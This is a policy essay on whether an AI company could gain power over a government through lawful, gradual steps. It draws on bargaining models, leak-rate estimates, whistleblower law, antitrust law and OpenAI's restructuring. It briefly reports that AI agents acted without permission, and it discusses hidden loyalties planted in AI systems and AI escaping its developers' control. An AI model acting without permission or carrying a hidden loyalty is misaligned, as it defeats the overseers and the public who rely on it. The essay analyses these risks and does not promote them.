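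In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory. Each slice is then c(1 − δ)², where c is the defender's cost of war and δ is the weight it gives to the next round compared with this one. Suppose c is 1, the value of owning all the territory for one round, and δ is 0.9. Each slice is then 1 per cent of the territory, and a defender that starts with half loses everything in 50 rounds without a war.

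The defender accepts because it can always fight next round instead. Postponing the war by one round reduces the defender's loss from fighting by a tenth, which is 0.1. Giving up 1 per cent of the territory for good also loses it 0.1, counting the land's value over all future rounds. At 1 per cent the defender is therefore indifferent between fighting now and accepting, and it does better to accept any smaller slice. The same calculation applies every round.

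A defender who looks ahead slows this process but doesn't stop it. If land had no effect on military strength, the challenger could take 10 per cent at once but no more. Because land does affect strength, the defender resists any loss above 1 per cent per round. A more patient defender, with a δ of 0.95, gives up only a quarter of 1 per cent per round and lasts 200 rounds.

The final outcome depends on how much a state's odds of winning improve as it gains land. If a state with 60 per cent of the land has only a 55 per cent chance of winning, then with the original numbers the challenger stops at 70 per cent of the territory. If that state's chance is 65 per cent, a challenger that begins with more than 30 per cent of the territory eventually takes everything, while one that begins with less has to give ground.

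In Fearon's model, fighting can still break out when the challenger cannot take small enough steps, or when a small gain would suddenly make it much stronger. A defender may fight for a place that would give the challenger such a gain (Fearon mentions rivers, mountains and the Golan Heights) because it expects much larger demands after losing it, and the challenger cannot credibly promise not to make them. This happens only if one of the states would already rather fight than accept the present division forever. Buying its last serious competitor might make an AI company suddenly stronger in this way, but renewing a contract would not.

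### A loss in ten steps

A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows how dependence affects a government's choice. Suppose a company's rise would take 50 points' worth of control over public decisions from the government. The government can confront the company by canceling its contracts or breaking it up. It always wins, but a confrontation at first does it 20 points' worth of harm. If the company demanded all 50 points at once, the government would resist.

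The company could instead gain the same control in ten steps of 5 points each, through contracts, mergers and tax concessions. Each step would make the government more dependent on the company and add 4 points to the harm from the next confrontation.

| Step | Total loss, including this step | Loss still to come, including this step | Cost of confrontation | How sure the government must be that the other steps will follow |
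|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 50 | 20 | 33% |
| 2 | 10 | 45 | 24 | 48% |
| 3 | 15 | 40 | 28 | 66% |
| 4 | 20 | 35 | 32 | 90% |
| 5 | 25 | 30 | 36 | Too late |
| 10 | 50 | 5 | 56 | Too late |

A government that judges each step by itself compares a loss of 5 points from the step with a loss of at least 20 from a confrontation, so it never resists. Keeping a running total doesn't help, even if a victory would undo all the earlier steps. By the tenth step the government has lost 50 points, but it would lose another 56 in a confrontation. Rising dependence protects the company by increasing the loss from a confrontation. If that loss had stayed at 20, the running total would have passed it at the fifth step.

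A government that looks ahead compares what it would lose by resisting with everything it still stands to lose if it doesn't. If it expects all ten steps, it resists at once, since 50 is more than 20. It could still gain by resisting at the fourth step, but from the fifth onwards it would lose more by resisting than it saved. If a victory also restored what it had already lost, it would have until the eighth step to resist.

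Real governments don't know which steps will follow. The last column assumes that either all the remaining steps will come or none will. At the first step, a government needs to be only 33 per cent sure that the rest will come to justify resisting, but it has seen only one contract. By the fourth step it has better evidence, but it needs to be 90 per cent sure. Officials who wait for proof may not get it until it is too late to act.

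Acting early means sometimes acting against companies that had no prospect of gaining control. Fearon models a similar problem in which a citizen may be badly off either because the ruler stole or because of bad luck. Without elections, the citizen can keep the ruler honest only by rebelling whenever times are bad. If bad luck strikes one year in five, the citizen deposes an honest ruler that often. A government that broke up every fast-growing supplier would likewise break up many that had no prospect of gaining control.

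Foresight works better in the ten-step example than in the bargaining model because the company takes steps of a fixed size and the government is certain to win. Fearon's challenger adjusts each demand to what the defender will tolerate, and the defender might lose the war. A company that noticed growing alarm could also adjust, by postponing a merger and asking for a smaller contract. The government would then lose very little by putting off the fight for another year, and would probably face the same choice when that year ended.

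### Do these models fit a company?

Fearon suggests that the bargaining model might also apply beyond war, to firms competing for market share and parties negotiating an electoral system. But an AI company differs from a hostile state in several ways, some of which favour the government.

A government has more choices than Fearon's defender, which can only accept or fight. Milder measures, such as attaching conditions to a merger or splitting a contract between suppliers, have a lower cost than a full confrontation and also reduce the cost of a later one. Suppose that, in the ten-step example, a second supplier limits the increase in the cost of confrontation to 1 point per step. At the fifth step, the running total is 25 points and the cost is 24. A government that tracked the total would then resist even without foresight, provided that winning would undo the earlier steps.

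The company also faces courts, competitors, legislators, foreign governments and its own employees. It has to keep each step small enough that none of them acts, which is harder than satisfying one opponent. But each may wait for another to go first, like the groups in Weingast's model, and the company may win some of them over. Bandeira (2024) studies constitutional limits that depend on self-interested enforcers, whom a leader can sway with bribes or threats of violence. A company on the lawful path can't use either, but it can offer contracts, campaign donations and jobs.

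In Fearon's model, states know their own strength, but a government may not know how much it depends on a supplier until it tries to do without that supplier. A government that overestimates its dependence may give in to a company it could have beaten. The company can also misjudge, and provoke a confrontation by asking for too much.

Much depends on how far each gain helps the company make the next one. If a contract brings in money and data that the company uses to build better AI and win a larger contract, a modest early lead could decide the outcome, as it does in Fearon's model when extra land greatly improves the odds of winning. An intelligence explosion would make this more likely. If each gain instead attracts new competitors, auditors and hostile voters, the company's influence could level off well short of control. The models cannot show which will happen, because Fearon assumes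 a relationship between territory and strength.

Small steps also give opponents time. Coup plotters try to win before soldiers can confer, but a company that needs ten years to gain power will face at least two American presidential elections. In that time, journalists can add up its contracts and competitors can catch up. Opponents may still fail to use the time. Davidson told AXRP that executive coups often involve much push and pull, and Venezuela's opposition lost after years of such struggle.

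Lawmakers could use the time to set a shared limit where none exists. Mittal and Weingast argue that constitutions survive new technology and other shocks by adapting, mainly through lawmaking. For example, a legislature might cap the share of the government's computing that any one company may supply. Exceeding the cap would then be a public violation, much like cancelling an election.

Election monitoring offers some evidence that outsiders can make a gradual abuse visible enough for people to act. Fearon reports that findings by domestic and foreign monitors prompted the mass protests in Ukraine in winter 2004–2005, which removed leaders who had tried to rig an election. But monitoring groups have multiplied and often contradict one another, and whether an election was fair is partly a matter of judgment. Compliance with a cap on computing power would be easier to measure, though a company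 could stay just below the cap and expand in ways nobody had thought to limit.

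## Would leaks and whistleblowers expose it?

Employees can see more of what their company does than any outside monitor can, and the leak argument relies on one of them talking. The protection this gives depends on how many people know about a plan and how long they have to keep it secret.

### How long can a group keep a secret?

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, turned this argument into a formula to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the belief that NASA faked the Moon landings. Suppose N people have to keep a secret for t years, and each has a probability p of giving it away in any one year. The chance of exposure is then

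L = 1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)ᴺ])

The term (1 − p)ᴺ is the chance that nobody talks in a given year, so the part in square brackets is the chance that somebody does. The rest of the formula adds up that risk over t years.

To estimate p, Grimes used three secrets that insiders exposed: the American government's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee experiment, in which doctors withheld penicillin from men with syphilis, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out. PRISM lasted six years, and Grimes counted all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency as participants, which gives a rate of about 4 leaks per million people per year. The FBI scandal also lasted six years but involved at most 500 people, so its rate is 60 times higher. Applied to a five-year plot, the two rates give these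 results:

| People who know | Chance of exposure at the PRISM rate | Chance of exposure at the FBI rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002% | 0.12% |
| 20 | 0.04% | 2.4% |
| 5,000 | 9.6% | 97% |

Grimes used the lower rate to give the conspiracy theories their best chance. Even at that rate, a Moon-landing hoax involving NASA's 411,000 staff would have had a 95 per cent chance of coming out in under four years, but about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with only a 5 per cent risk of exposure.

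The most obvious weakness of the estimate is that all three secrets came out. The data leave out successful conspiracies, so the true leak rate could be lower. Grimes accepts this but thinks his other assumptions more than make up for it. For example, he counts the agency's whole staff as knowing about PRISM, though most probably did not. If only 3,000 people knew, the rate would be ten times higher, but a group of 20 would still face only a 0.4 per cent risk of exposure.

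The model also assumes that people leak independently of one another, an assumption that *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) states more explicitly. In a company, someone who speaks out may encourage others to do the same, and a dismissal may silence them. A leak also doesn't always expose anything. Frederic Whitehurst, who revealed the FBI's faulty forensics, sent his superiors several hundred letters about the problem between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored him.

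After these corrections, the model still gives little reassurance about a very small plot. Even at the FBI rate, 20 conspirators would probably keep their secret for five years, and Grimes thinks that lasting secrets survive mainly because few people know them. If AI let one executive act without accomplices, insider leaks would offer little protection. But the formula leaves out discovery by outsiders, who might find a loyalty hidden in an AI system.

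### Working in plain sight

A better test could expose a secret loyalty years after a company planted it in an AI, even if nobody talked, as in Davidson's "GPT-7" example. The company's leaders would have to worry about every future advance in testing. A head of state who wants obedient AI has an easier task, because they can use their public office to give plausible reasons for requesting it.

On AXRP, Davidson described how leaders carry out executive coups largely in public view. They put supporters in the courts and the legislature, change the law to centralise power, and offer an ideology for their followers to rally behind. He thought that current law might allow a government to program military robots to follow the head of state's instructions. Opponents know about these steps as they happen, but they have to persuade others that the official reasons are bad, which is much harder than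 producing a secret document.

A company that gains power lawfully can similarly tell the defence ministry that its system is the best available and tell legislators that a proposed rule would slow innovation. Both claims may be true, and the people making them may believe them. Thousands of employees can work on the contract and the lobbying campaign without having any wrongdoing to disclose.

The leak argument fails against the lawful path as a whole. For a leak to stop a power grab, someone has to reveal the plan and the revelation has to make others act. Proof of a coup plot would almost certainly make others act, since it gives the police a reason to make arrests. Lawful accumulation is often public already, because the company has announced the contract or described its share structure in a public filing. But this news is unlikely to make others act, because prosecutors have no crime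 to charge and the company hasn't crossed a line that everyone expects everyone else to defend. Involving more people raises the chance of a leak but not the chance that others act on it.

### What employees may legally report

Whistleblower laws could still help if they protected employees who warn about legal conduct, but most protect only reports of lawbreaking. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), ordinary whistleblower law did not help them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put nearly $2 million of OpenAI equity at risk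 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, goes further. Its whistleblower section, which FindLaw reproduces, forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a violation of the state's AI transparency rules or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk" but need not involve a crime.

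Under the definition in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. The AI model must also give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A company that gradually makes itself indispensable to that government does none of these things.

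Under SB 53, any employee may report lawbreaking, but only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents may report a catastrophic risk that involves no violation. That group probably includes safety researchers but not a salesperson who negotiates with the army, even though the salesperson may know most about the army's dependence on the company.

Even a protected report may not lead to action. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law. It also notes that SB 53 doesn't cover contractors and that the fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, although an employee can also sue for damages.

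The federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), is broader. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress or their own managers, and an employee who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double back pay.

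The bill's best ground for protecting an employee worried about a company's power is "national security". The employee could argue that an army that cannot function without one supplier is in danger. But the danger would have to be specific, and the company must have failed to respond to it. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to drop the second requirement, because an employer could use any response as a defense, even a cosmetic one. They also want the bill to cover violations of state AI laws and to protect people who go public after official channels have failed.

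The table shows how California's rules and the federal bill would apply to four hypothetical reports. The answers are rough because courts haven't yet settled what much of the wording means.

| What an employee reports | California | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| The company hid a serious safety incident that state law required it to disclose | Protected | Only if the incident also shows an unaddressed danger or a breach of federal law |
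| An executive planted a hidden loyalty in a model that the army uses | Protected if it broke a law or meets the definition of catastrophic risk | Probably protected, as a danger to national security |
| The army can no longer replace the company's system | Not protected | Possibly protected, if the danger is specific and the company ignored it |
| The company legally uses a large share of its computing power for lobbying | Not protected | Not protected |

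The federal bill is not yet law. It had not moved since it was referred to a Senate committee in May 2025, according to a June 2026 update of Legisletter's *S. 1792*, and Gitau and colleagues were still urging Congress to pass it in July. A House discussion draft, Rep. Obernolte's office's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also has a section against retaliation. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would override state AI laws for three years. This could weaken some of California's protections.

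The European Union's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in many fields, and the EU's AI Act extends that protection to people who report violations of the act. The directive is more generous than the American rules in some respects, since it counts conduct that defeats the purpose of an EU rule as a breach and protects some disclosures to the public. LawAI adds that the directive covers whistleblowers' relatives and SB 53 does not, even though couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI. But an employee has to connect the concern to a particular EU rule, so a warning that a ministry has come to depend on one supplier would not qualify by itself.

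### What happened when two insiders spoke out

Two resignations in autumn 2026 give some idea of what happens when insiders speak out about conduct that is mostly legal and already public. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic for three years, resigned on 8 September and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought the companies' safety work was genuine but inadequate. He said that researchers saw the dangers and carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

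The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Stanciuc observed that Hubinger had said this openly while still employed at Anthropic, so it was not a leak.

David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later, after three and a half years. He had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He gave his reasons for leaving in The Atlantic on 3 October, and repeated to NPR that the company's culture was broken (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

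Robinson mainly criticized "iterative deployment", a policy OpenAI defends in public, under which it releases a model, looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's objection that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. The News International reported that OpenAI was pausing training at the time, but the timing alone doesn't show that Robinson's essay contributed to the pause.

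Politicians responded to the growing alarm. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that a week after Coxon resigned, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Senator John Kennedy was preparing a bill for an AI "kill switch", and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. But *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) found no timetable for a vote on any of the three proposals. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate but might not do so quickly. The resignation was only one cause of their response, since OpenAI had also disclosed a series of incidents in which its AI agents acted without permission.

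Both men were mainly worried about accidents and loss of control, so their cases are an imperfect guide to warnings about corporate power. Coxon came closest to that subject when he argued that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems. The cases show that insiders will speak without proof of a crime, and that politicians may listen. But a warning about human extinction is much more alarming than one about a procurement contract, and in the first weeks even the extinction warnings led only to proposals with no vote scheduled.

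### Facts that outsiders still lack

A defender of the leak argument can reply that lawful accumulation of power may be visible in outline while many important details stay private. The public may know that a ministry has signed a contract but not that switching suppliers would take three years. Competitors may not know how far a company's unreleased models exceed the ones it sells. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of a company's computing power goes to customers, to its own research and to political work. Leaking any of these facts could change what officials do, even if it revealed no crime.

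This is a good reply, especially early on. In the ten-step example, the government had the most to gain from resisting at the first step, when it had seen only one contract. A leaked sales forecast that listed the next nine contracts could justify acting at once. Leaks could also help departments combine what they know when each sees only a small part of the company's growth. But a company on this path may never have written such a forecast, because it can reach the same position by winning one contract after another.

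Employees who reveal confidential facts also take a bigger risk than those who resign and criticise company policy. Bot Mutiny describes reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The TechCrunch article that Bot Mutiny summarises reported no connection between the dismissals and Robinson's departure.

Compulsory disclosure would depend less on individual courage than whistleblowing does. In *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars*, Moini argues that large AI developers should publish audited accounts, important contracts and details of their governance even if they never sell shares to the public. American law generally requires a private company to start reporting once it has $10 million in assets and either 2,000 registered shareholders or 500 who are not accredited investors. Most employee shareholders don't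 count towards the total, so a very valuable company with a few hundred institutional investors can stay below the threshold. Moini would add other triggers, such as revenue or market value.

Reporting rules can reveal a lot about a company. Anthropic's filing to go public, for example, disclosed its lease commitments and the exact terms of its founders' voting control. The rules also give employees a little more protection. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, staff of listed companies may have a claim under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act if they report securities fraud or a breach of the market regulator's rules. The act might therefore protect an employee who reported that the company had misled shareholders about a major government contract, but it would not protect one who objected that an accurately reported contract gave the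 company too much power.

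## Would legal liability stop it?

The threat of prison cannot deter a company from accumulating power lawfully, so in that sense the argument from law fails by definition. For example, an employee who objects to an accurately reported contract has no evidence of a crime to give a prosecutor. A skeptic can still ask how far a company could get without breaking a law. If it could not get very far, an ambitious company would soon have to choose between stopping and committing a crime, and the law would still protect the public.

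### The crimes in a coup

Under American federal law, two or more people who agree to overthrow the government by force commit seditious conspiracy, which carries up to 20 years in prison. The agreement is the crime, so prosecutors can bring charges before any attack. Joining a rebellion carries up to 10 years in prison and a ban from federal office. Waging war on the United States is treason, which can carry the death penalty. A company that hacked military systems would also break computer crime laws.

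These penalties deter people who expect to lose, or who expect their opponents to stay in power. Stewart Rhodes, the leader of the Oath Keepers militia, was sentenced to 18 years in prison for seditious conspiracy after the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, but President Trump commuted his sentence in January 2025. AI may also open a gap in the law, because a conspiracy needs at least two people and an AI system is not a person. An executive who planned a coup with AI alone might not be guilty of seditious conspiracy, though carrying out the plan would still involve many other people.

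### What a company may legally do

American law does not forbid a company from becoming a monopoly. In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the Supreme Court held that a company monopolises illegally if it has monopoly power and deliberately gained or kept that power by some means other than "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". Grinnell had 87 per cent of the national market for insurer-approved alarm monitoring, and it lost because it had bought competitors and made agreements to divide the market. A developer that reached 87 per cent because customers preferred its model would not break the law. It could also charge high prices, which the Court said in 2004 are not illegal by themselves.

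Antitrust law bars a dominant company from shutting out competitors, but proving a violation takes years. The Justice Department sued Google over internet search in October 2020. In August 2024 a judge ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly, partly by paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default. The judge ordered remedies in September 2025 but did not break up the company. The Federal Trade Commission sued Meta in December 2020 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and lost in November 2025 because it could not show that Meta still had a monopoly. An AI company could change the market several times while such a case was under way.

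Merger law gives the government more power to intervene. The authorities can sue to block a merger that may substantially lessen competition before any harm occurs, without showing that anyone misbehaved. They would have a strong case against the merger of Apex and Paradox in Hadshar's scenario. But the court would judge the merger by its effect on prices, quality and choice, and would have no reason to consider whether the president could still say no to the merged company.

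Antitrust law also generally exempts lobbying. In *Noerr* (1961), railroads had hired a publicity firm to turn the public and lawmakers against the trucking industry, and the firm presented some of its material as the work of independent groups. The Supreme Court held that competitors may campaign together for laws that hurt a rival, even if that is their only purpose. *Pennington* (1965) confirmed that this protection covers lobbying executive officials as well as legislators. The main exception is for shams, such as baseless lawsuits filed only to burden a competitor with legal costs. A frontier developer that sincerely wants a favourable rule can therefore lobby for it without antitrust liability, even if its reasons are selfish.

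In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court decided that the government may not limit what companies spend on political messages if they act independently of candidates. An appeals court soon allowed unlimited donations to groups that only spend independently, now called super PACs. Companies still cannot give directly to federal candidates, and federal contractors cannot donate to super PACs either. That second ban covers a company that supplies the army, but not its founders and investors, who can give super PACs as much of their own money as they like.

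Bribery remains a crime, though the Supreme Court has read the federal statutes narrowly. Bob McDonnell, a governor of Virginia, and his family took more than $175,000 in loans and gifts from a businessman who wanted state universities to study his dietary supplement, and McDonnell arranged meetings for him. In 2016 the Court threw out McDonnell's conviction because arranging a meeting or hosting an event is not by itself an "official act". In *Snyder* (2024), an Indiana mayor received $13,000 from a truck dealer after the city bought about $1.1 million of its trucks. The Court held that the main federal law on state and local corruption covers bribes, which officials agree to beforehand, but not rewards given afterwards without a prior agreement.

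Federal officials face stricter rules. Rewarding them for an official act is a crime even if the reward comes later, and they may not work on a matter that affects a company they are discussing a job with. But an official may make a decision that pleases a developer, leave the government, and then take a well-paid job with that developer, as long as nobody arranged it in advance and the official respects the limits on lobbying former colleagues.

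A company could combine all these freedoms. Suppose it supplies most federal agencies because its models are the best, and a senator proposes a rule requiring agencies to keep a second supplier. The company and its competitors in other markets lobby against the rule together. Its founders pay for advertisements against the senator. Officials who opposed the rule later join the company. A prosecutor would need evidence of an exchange, but there may have been no exchange, because officials can guess what a future employer would like.

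### Whom the directors answer to

Corporate law might restrain directors where criminal law does not, because it defines whose interests they must serve. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe the company and its shareholders duties of care and loyalty. Judges rarely second-guess a business decision that directors made in good faith and on reasonable information. But directors who knowingly let a company break the law violate their duty of loyalty, even if the crime is profitable. The law therefore discourages a coup but encourages directors to gain power lawfully, since making the company indispensable to the government through honest sales fulfills their duties.

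OpenAI's business, like Anthropic, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance profit against other interests. Under Delaware's statute, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, and they must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. A citizen, a competitor or a government department that thinks the company has become too powerful has no such claim. Shareholders who sued would have to show that no person of sound judgment would have struck the balance the directors chose, or that the directors were careless or had a conflict of interest. They would also be suing to make their own company less powerful, and probably less profitable.

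### OpenAI's change of structure

The state has much more control over a charity. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It later added a for-profit business under the nonprofit's control to raise money. In 2024 OpenAI's leaders planned to turn the business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer oversee.

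A nonprofit has no shareholders, so the state attorney general protects the interests of the people it is meant to serve. In OpenAI's case, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, hired outside lawyers and financial advisers, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

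In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California Attorney General Rob Bonta to intervene, objecting that assets built up for charity would end up with investors. The San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* put those assets at more than $300 billion, roughly investors' valuation of the whole company at the time, and pointed out that Bonta could require OpenAI to transfer them to other nonprofits. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) replied that the petition rested on "serious misconceptions" about its charitable purpose.

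By then OpenAI had already changed its plan. In early May 2025, after pressure from both attorneys general, it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Jennings spent several more months negotiating and said in October 2025 that she would not object to the revised plan. The main conditions were these:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the directors of the public benefit corporation and can remove them.
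- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore the shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the corporation's board, and within a year at least one more nonprofit director must also be independent of it.
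- The attorney general receives advance notice of significant changes in governance.

The safety rule is stronger than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation because it removes profit from the balance. But the two boards can share most of their members, which makes it harder for one to restrain the other. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did try to assert itself in November 2023 by dismissing Sam Altman as chief executive, but almost all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The episode weakens Weissman's claim that the board never tried, but it supports the worry that the board's legal powers may not work in practice.

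The attorneys general probably stopped OpenAI from fully separating its business from the nonprofit. They then shaped the replacement plan and let it go ahead. It is uncertain how much credit they deserve, since OpenAI also faced a lawsuit, the petition and criticism from former employees, and the account of their influence comes from Jennings's own office. The approval also helped OpenAI, because a company that the state has reviewed and cleared can raise money and sign contracts more easily. Fortune (2025) called Jennings's decision a "critical regulatory hurdle" that the company had cleared, and reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft.

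The conditions concern safety and fair treatment of the nonprofit. They don't limit how large OpenAI may grow, what it may sell to the government or how much it may lobby. They do require the corporation to follow OpenAI's 2018 charter, which commits it to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". An attorney general could try to rely on that phrase. A court would then have to decide when lawful growth unduly concentrates power, and nobody has tested whether a court would do so. Competitors that began as ordinary companies never made a comparable promise to the state.

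### A lawsuit that came too late

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it about $44 million, sued in 2024 to enforce its original purpose. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves, and accused Microsoft of helping them. Musk asked that any damages go to OpenAI's nonprofit and that Altman leave its board. Bonta declined to join the case.

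Musk's suit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. After three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours to reject his claims on 18 May. They found that he had missed a three-year deadline for suing and did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (Fortune, 2026). The verdict was only advisory, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit (The Decoder, 2026). The dismissal stands unless that court reverses it.

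According to the Daily Journal, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said the jury had found Musk's accusations to be "stories, not facts". But the jurors answered only the question about timing, so the verdict does not establish whether the restructuring was lawful.

Deadlines like these make gradual changes especially hard to challenge. A coup has an obvious date, but a company's change over seven years has many possible ones, and the early steps may look harmless. In early 2025, when Musk asked for an order to stop the restructuring, Gonzalez Rogers called the claim of irreparable harm a stretch. Fifteen months later the jury decided that Musk had waited too long. The two decisions applied different legal tests, but a future plaintiff could also find that once the harm is clear enough to show, too little time is left to sue.

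Even a timely lawsuit would have covered only part of the public's interest. Gonzalez Rogers ruled that AI's possible danger to human survival was outside the scope of the trial. The court had to decide whether particular people had broken a promise about particular assets. Another plaintiff would need their own promise to enforce, and most people affected by a frontier developer have never received one.

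### When the law protects the company

Once a company is large, the legal system also gives it ways to resist the government. The Takings Clause protects its datacenters from seizure without payment, and the company can sue for damages if officials break a contract. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the government had promised certain banks favourable accounting rules, which Congress later abolished. The Supreme Court held that Congress could change the law but the government still had to compensate the banks. A developer with long government contracts could make a change of policy expensive in the same way, although most federal contracts let the government cancel at any time if it pays for work already done.

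Companies can also invoke free speech. Anthropic did so, and a federal court in California found that one of the Pentagon's actions had punished it for its views, although an appeals court upheld another action. xAI, the developer of Grok, has had less success using speech and property rights to fight a California law that requires companies to describe their training data. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reported that a district court had refused to suspend the law and that California was asking the appeals court to agree. These rights also protect small firms and dissidents, and a government that could ignore them would be dangerous in other ways. But they partly undercut the argument that the law would stop a power grab, because the courts that would punish executives for a coup would also protect their company from officials who tried to reduce its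 power without proper legal authority.

Antitrust law can even work against restraint, by discouraging competitors from slowing down together. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay that urged AI companies to cooperate on slowing development and strengthening safety. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of subscribers across the country. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, explained their argument that an agreement to improve AI more slowly would give subscribers less for their money.

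The subscribers accept that any company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object to what they call a "shortcut", in which companies agree among themselves to slow down. This follows the distinction in *Noerr*. Competitors can lobby together to weaken or strengthen a safety rule, but they take a legal risk if they adopt the stronger rule by private agreement.

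To win, the subscribers must first prove an agreement. Executives who publicly support the same idea have not necessarily agreed to do anything, and since 2007 the Supreme Court has required more than similar behaviour before such a case can go ahead. The subscribers also cite a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The employees were asking governments to support a global effort, so the statement looks more like lobbying than a private deal.

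If there was an agreement, its good purpose might not make it lawful. An American engineers' society once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would produce dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as a justification, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies could argue that a narrow agreement on testing differs from a ban on price competition, but a court might disagree. A successful antitrust plaintiff recovers three times the damage, and with a nationwide class of subscribers the total could be very large. A cautious legal department might therefore advise against talks that a court would have allowed.

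Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an exemption. Senator Josh Hawley said that "there is no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history cooperate outside antitrust law, because they could use the opportunity to collude. President Trump rejected calls for AI regulation altogether. A promise from the administration not to prosecute would not stop private lawsuits unless a statute gave it that effect. One such statute is the Defense Production Act, which the government used during the COVID-19 pandemic to let competing medical suppliers coordinate with a defence against antitrust claims.

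Hawley's objection is serious. A pact among the leading companies could freeze their lead, keep smaller developers out and give its members more influence over the government. By blocking such a pact, antitrust law would protect the public from the kind of power it is supposed to prevent. Whether the law helps or hurts depends on the agreement. A published safety standard that outsiders can inspect and newcomers can meet would restrain the leaders, while a private understanding about when to release new models could entrench them, and the current rules make both legally risky.

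### Harm along the way

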